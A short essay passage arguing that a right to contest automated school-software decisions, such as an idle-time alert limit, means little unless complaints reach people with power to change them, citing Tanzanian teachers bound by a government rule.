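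A right to contest is worth little if complaints reach only people who can't act on them. If a student objects that an alert after five idle minutes comes too soon, her teacher can ignore the alert but may be unable to change the limit. The school could collect such complaints and take them to the company, and a public body could require the company to answer. Teachers also need a way to take their own complaints to someone with the authority to act. The problem for the Tanzanian teachers who copied out their lesson plans by hand was a government rule, which no software setting could change.
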